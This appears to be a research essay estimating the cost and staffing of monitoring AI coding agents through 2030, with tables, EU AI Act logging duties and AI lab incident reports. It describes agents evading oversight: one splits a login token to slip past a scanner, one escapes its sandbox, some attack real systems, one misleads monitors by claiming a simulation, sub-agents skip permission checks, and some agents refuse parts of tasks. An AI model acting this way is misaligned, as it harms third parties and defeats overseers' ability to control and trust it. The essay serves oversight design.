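| *V* | New tokens per day | 1 billion | *A* × *H* × *T* |
| *c* | Share of the text that the monitor reads | 100% | Assumption |
| *p* | Monitor's price per million tokens | $3 | Gemini 4 Neon |
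| *L* | Tokens per transcript | 125,000 | Close to the CompanyBench average |
| *f* | Share of transcripts that the monitor flags | 2% | Assumption |
| *m* | Tokens a person reads per flag | 10,000 | Assumption |
| *R* | Tokens a person reads per hour | 20,000 | 250 words per minute |

The agents produce 8,000 transcripts a day, each covering about an hour's work. Reading them all would take people 50,000 hours, so the company would need 6,250 full-time readers to keep up with 1,000 developers. A monitor can read everything once for $3,000. It flags 160 transcripts, which take half an hour each to review, or 80 hours in total. That is a day's work for ten full-time reviewers, and even at $50 an hour they cost $4,000, more than the monitor.

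The number of tokens a person reads per flag is the least certain value, because AI companies don't seem to publish how long their reviewers spend on each case. Ten thousand tokens may be enough to check the passages a monitor points to. If people read every flagged transcript in full, the company needs 125 reviewers instead of ten.

### The same company in 2030

Suppose the company's agent-hours double every year, the price of input tokens keeps falling by a third a year, and everything else stays the same, including the monitor's 2% flag rate. Each hour of work still counts as one transcript, because a longer record gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A five-day run therefore counts as 120 transcripts.

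| End of year | New tokens per day | Monitoring cost per day | Flags per day | Reviewers needed | Flag rate that ten reviewers can handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 billion | $3,000 | 160 | 10 | 2% |
| 2027 | 2 billion | $4,000 | 320 | 20 | 1% |
| 2028 | 4 billion | $5,300 | 640 | 40 | 0.5% |
| 2029 | 8 billion | $7,100 | 1,280 | 80 | 0.25% |
| 2030 | 16 billion | $9,500 | 2,560 | 160 | 0.125% |

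The monitoring bill roughly triples in four years, but the number of reviewers grows 16-fold, because human reading doesn't get cheaper or faster.

Sixteen times as many agent-hours would mean about five agents per developer, running day and night. This estimate may be too low, because spending on Claude Code per developer grew 20-fold in nine months at the company that He and colleagues studied. If agent-hours tripled each year, the invented company's agents would produce 81 billion tokens a day by the end of 2030. The company would pay $48,000 a day for monitoring and need 810 reviewers, almost one for every developer.

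### What longer windows would change

This growth in volume is possible under the plateau, steady growth and jump scenarios for context windows, which differ in how much of a long job's record a monitor can read at once. If task length follows the slower trend, the longest jobs that agents complete half the time will leave records of about 116 million tokens by the end of 2030.

| End of 2030 | Plateau | Steady growth | Jump |
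|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's window | 1 million | 16 million | 100 million |
| Pieces needed for a record of 116 million tokens | 116 | 8 | 2 |
| Chance that two related events fall in the same piece | 0.9% | 13% | 50% |
| Compactions during the job, if the agent compacts at 90% of its window | about 130 | 8 | 1 |
| Reviewers needed | 159 | 150 | 120 |

If the pieces are equal and two related events occur at random points, the chance that both fall in the same piece is one divided by the number of pieces. Related events are often close together, so the real chance is higher.

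The last row also assumes that half of all false alarms happen because the monitor can't see an earlier approval, and that these disappear when the approval is in the same piece as the action. For example, a user may tell an agent on Monday to delete an old database, and the agent deletes it on Thursday. A monitor that reads only Thursday's work sees no reason for the deletion. Even in the jump scenario, the resulting drop in false alarms reduces the number of reviewers the company needs by only a quarter, while growth in volume multiplies it by 16.

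The monitor must also be accurate across a long window, or it will miss both the approval and the deletion, though one with a short window can partly compensate by searching the earlier record for approvals. The larger difference may be in compaction. In the plateau scenario, a single job can produce about 130 summaries, any of which can omit a rule that the agent was supposed to follow.

### The cost of monitoring one session

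Suppose an agent takes 500 turns, each of which adds 2,000 tokens, and never compacts its context. Its record grows to a million tokens. The agent rereads 249.5 million tokens of earlier text in total, which costs about $37 at Gemini 4 Neon's cached price of 15 cents per million. The new text costs another $3, so the total is about $40, not counting what the agent writes.

A monitor that reads the record once, at the end, costs $3. If it reads at regular intervals, it can cache what it has already read. Each extra pass then rereads half a million cached tokens on average, so *q* passes cost 3 + 0.075 × (*q* − 1) dollars.

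| When the monitor reads the record so far | Tokens it reads | Cost | Compared with the agent's $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 million | $3.00 | 7% |
| Every 50 turns (10 passes) | 5.5 million | $3.68 | 9% |
| Every 10 turns (50 passes) | 25.5 million | $6.68 | 17% |
| After every turn (500 passes) | 250.5 million | $40.43 | 100% |

The monitor's output adds little to the cost unless it reads very often. At 1,000 tokens per pass, the output costs 15 cents for ten passes and $7.50 for 500. Google Cloud's charge for writing to the cache, which starts in January 2027, adds at most 75 cents to any row. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a smaller model at half the price, would halve the cost of every row but might miss more.

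Companies can therefore afford to have a capable model read a whole session, and even check in ten times along the way. Rereading everything after each turn doubles the cost of the work, which is hard to justify for routine tasks.

Monitoring costs more relative to the agent's input when the agent compacts its context. If the same agent compacts every 50 turns, its input costs about $6.70, excluding the summaries. The record is as long as before, so a single monitoring pass still costs $3, or 45% of the agent's input bill. As developers find cheaper ways to run agents, monitoring will take up a larger share of the total cost unless it becomes cheaper too.

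### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend and cover

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing used to run models) being monitored. In the 500-turn session, 20% of the agent's input cost would pay for about 68 monitoring passes, or one every seven turns.

OpenAI instead uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this in training and tests that involve tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It requires monitoring of Astra whenever that model uses tools.

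OpenAI told reporters it won't pass the cost of its new AI safety monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It didn't disclose what share of its total computing the monitors cover, so readers can't convert the 20% into a company-wide budget.

Anthropic has published more about coverage. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's 186-page report, lists how much internal traffic its monitors read after the fact:

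| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent programs | Output only | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

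A second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read. Eight people could manage that even if each run took six hours to read. The filters therefore work well enough to protect the reviewers' time, but we can't tell from the number of remaining runs how many real problems the filters discard.

The low coverage in the fourth row matters because, according to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic of that kind. In ten of UK AISI's 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents acted against real targets on the internet. A monitor that reads a random 0.2% of runs has a 2% chance of seeing any of those ten. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its leading models.

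### Twenty thousand false alarms a day

Higher coverage creates a staffing problem. Suppose a large provider's agents produce a million harmless transcripts a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 2% of them, or 20,000. At half an hour each, reviewing these false alarms would take 10,000 hours a day, the work of 1,250 full-time reviewers. Even if reviewers could dismiss each one in six minutes, the provider would need 250 of them for false alarms alone.

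Let *N* be the number of transcripts per day, *t* the hours per flag, *S* the number of reviewers and *h* the hours each works. The team can keep up only if

*N* × *f* × *t* ≤ *S* × *h*, so *f* ≤ *Sh*/(*Nt*).

With the same staff and the same time per flag, the flag rate has to fall as fast as the number of transcripts grows. Twenty reviewers can handle 320 flags a day, or 0.032% of a million transcripts. After four years of doubling, they could handle only 0.002%, or one in 50,000. These limits include flags for real problems, so the false alarm rate has to be lower still.

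A company can reach such a low rate by setting its monitor to flag only blatant cases, but the monitor will then miss more real problems. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a small model they had trained to spot insecure code caught all of it and wrongly flagged 3% of the safe code. That rate is excellent for a benchmark, but it is almost a hundred times what the 20 reviewers could handle.

Monitoring in several stages is more promising. If a second monitor checks the 20,000 false alarms and wrongly confirms 2% of them, 400 remain. The benefit is smaller if the two monitors tend to make the same mistakes, and each stage also misses some real problems.

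Anthropic reviewed transcripts in two stages when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The first stage searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. At half an hour each, a person would have needed 4.6 million hours to read the flagged transcripts, or about 2,300 years of full-time work. Claude read them instead in the second stage, and found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

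That is encouraging, but four known cases are a small test of the miss rate. An earlier scan had covered about 141,000 transcripts that the company believed could involve internet access. It left out another set that did involve internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. A filter can thus mistakenly exclude a serious case before any monitor or person reads it.

### Accuracy over days of work

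The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. At 125,000 new tokens an hour, even the shortest run would produce more than a million tokens. Monitoring therefore already has to handle records longer than the context windows of the leading models.

A longer run also gives an agent more opportunities to get around a control in small steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. A monitor that judges one action at a time could approve each of these steps.

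OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can stop the session until the user has looked at it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor but gave no miss rate.

More text doesn't always help a monitor, because some of it can be misleading. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read the agent's reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because they relied on the agent's claims that the environment wasn't real. A monitor therefore has to check the agent's account against its tool results, even if the two are hours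 apart.

### Logs, and what the law requires

Monitoring depends on logs, and a small mistake can remove many of them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons risks didn't run on conversations with the contractors who rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic could check for misuse afterwards only because it had kept transcripts. A company should therefore store the full record separately from its monitor's flags and set up an alarm for when flags stop arriving.

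The European Union's AI Act will soon require some logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A coding agent at a software company will usually fall outside both groups.

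Three articles matter most for agents:

- **Record-keeping.** High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.
- **Design for oversight.** The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.
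- **Duties of users.** Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out.

The Act doesn't specify what share of the logs anyone has to read. Oversight has to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a company still has to decide on coverage and staffing itself. Automation bias will also be a practical problem, because a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms in a row may easily dismiss a real one.

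The invented company could easily store six months of complete transcripts, which would take up about 730 GB today and 12 TB at the 2030 rate. But six months can be too short a retention period for agents with persistent memory, which may still follow a note after the company has deleted the record of where it came from. It would be safer to keep each note's history for as long as any agent can read the note, plus the retention period.

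### Speed where harm is fast

Some problems can wait for a slow review. According to Webull's account of Anthropic's report, some Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. The delay wasted time, but someone could still do the work.

Reviewers have less time when an agent attacks a real company or deletes its data. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, the on-call teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the work. These two steps can take an hour, during which an agent can add another 125,000 tokens to its record. The internal model that OpenAI described in July took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and publish its work on the internet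 against instructions.

Checking only before the agent does something it can't undo would cost less than checking every turn. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an Anthropic study of agents, 0.8% of tool calls on the company's public API are irreversible. At that rate, the 500-turn session contains about four irreversible calls, if each turn makes one call. Having the monitor read the full record before each of them would cost about $3.20 instead of $40, and the agent would have to wait for the monitor only about four times.

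Those four calls are hard to recognise in advance. Sending an email is clearly irreversible, but a harmless-looking command can start a program that sends thousands. After its own incident, AISI used real-time monitoring, but it also restricted internet access more tightly and redesigned the tests.

### Would better-behaved agents need less reading?

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because there is some evidence that developers are making agents more reliable. According to jc-aiwiki, Claude's success rate on the hardest coding tasks inside Anthropic doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its own incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

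Better behaviour by agents would reduce harm, but reviewers might still have as much to read. Suppose one in a thousand of the invented company's transcripts contains a serious problem today, or eight a day. If that rate fell tenfold by 2030 while the volume of transcripts grew 16-fold, there would be about 13 a day. False alarms would also grow with the volume, since they come from harmless transcripts.

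Someone also has to establish that the agents are safer. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one transcript in 10,000 is bad, a reviewer has to check about 30,000 random transcripts and find no problems. Showing that fewer than one in 100,000 is bad takes about 300,000 transcripts. Tests before release can't fully replace this review, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as in the Mythos 5 incident.

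The objection is stronger for low-stakes work. If an agent can only format documents, and a user can easily undo any mistake, a company can reasonably read a small random sample of its work and use the reviewers' time for agents that handle money, personal data or AI research. Anthropic already has to ration its reviewers' time. Some of its riskier training environments were still on hold at the end of August because people had to review them manually first.

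### Could permissions and result checks replace reading?

A second objection is that companies should restrict what agents can do and check what they produce, instead of reading how they work. An agent without internet access can't attack anyone online, whatever it writes in its transcript. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Restricting permissions also costs almost nothing per transcript and creates no false alarms for people to read, so companies should do it first wherever an action could cause serious damage.

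But restrictions fail, and a company needs a way to detect when they do. In Anthropic's tests, someone had misconfigured the environment, so the models had internet access even though their instructions said they had none. OpenAI's model got past a scanner that was working as designed. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies have moved quickly to contain their agents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind AI's capabilities. An agent can also do harm with permissions it needs. For example, an agent with permission to edit a company's code can weaken a security check, and the tests may still pass.

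In another case from Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's agents, so it found out only because the jobs were gone. Controls it has since added would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm that without a record, which restrictions alone don't provide.
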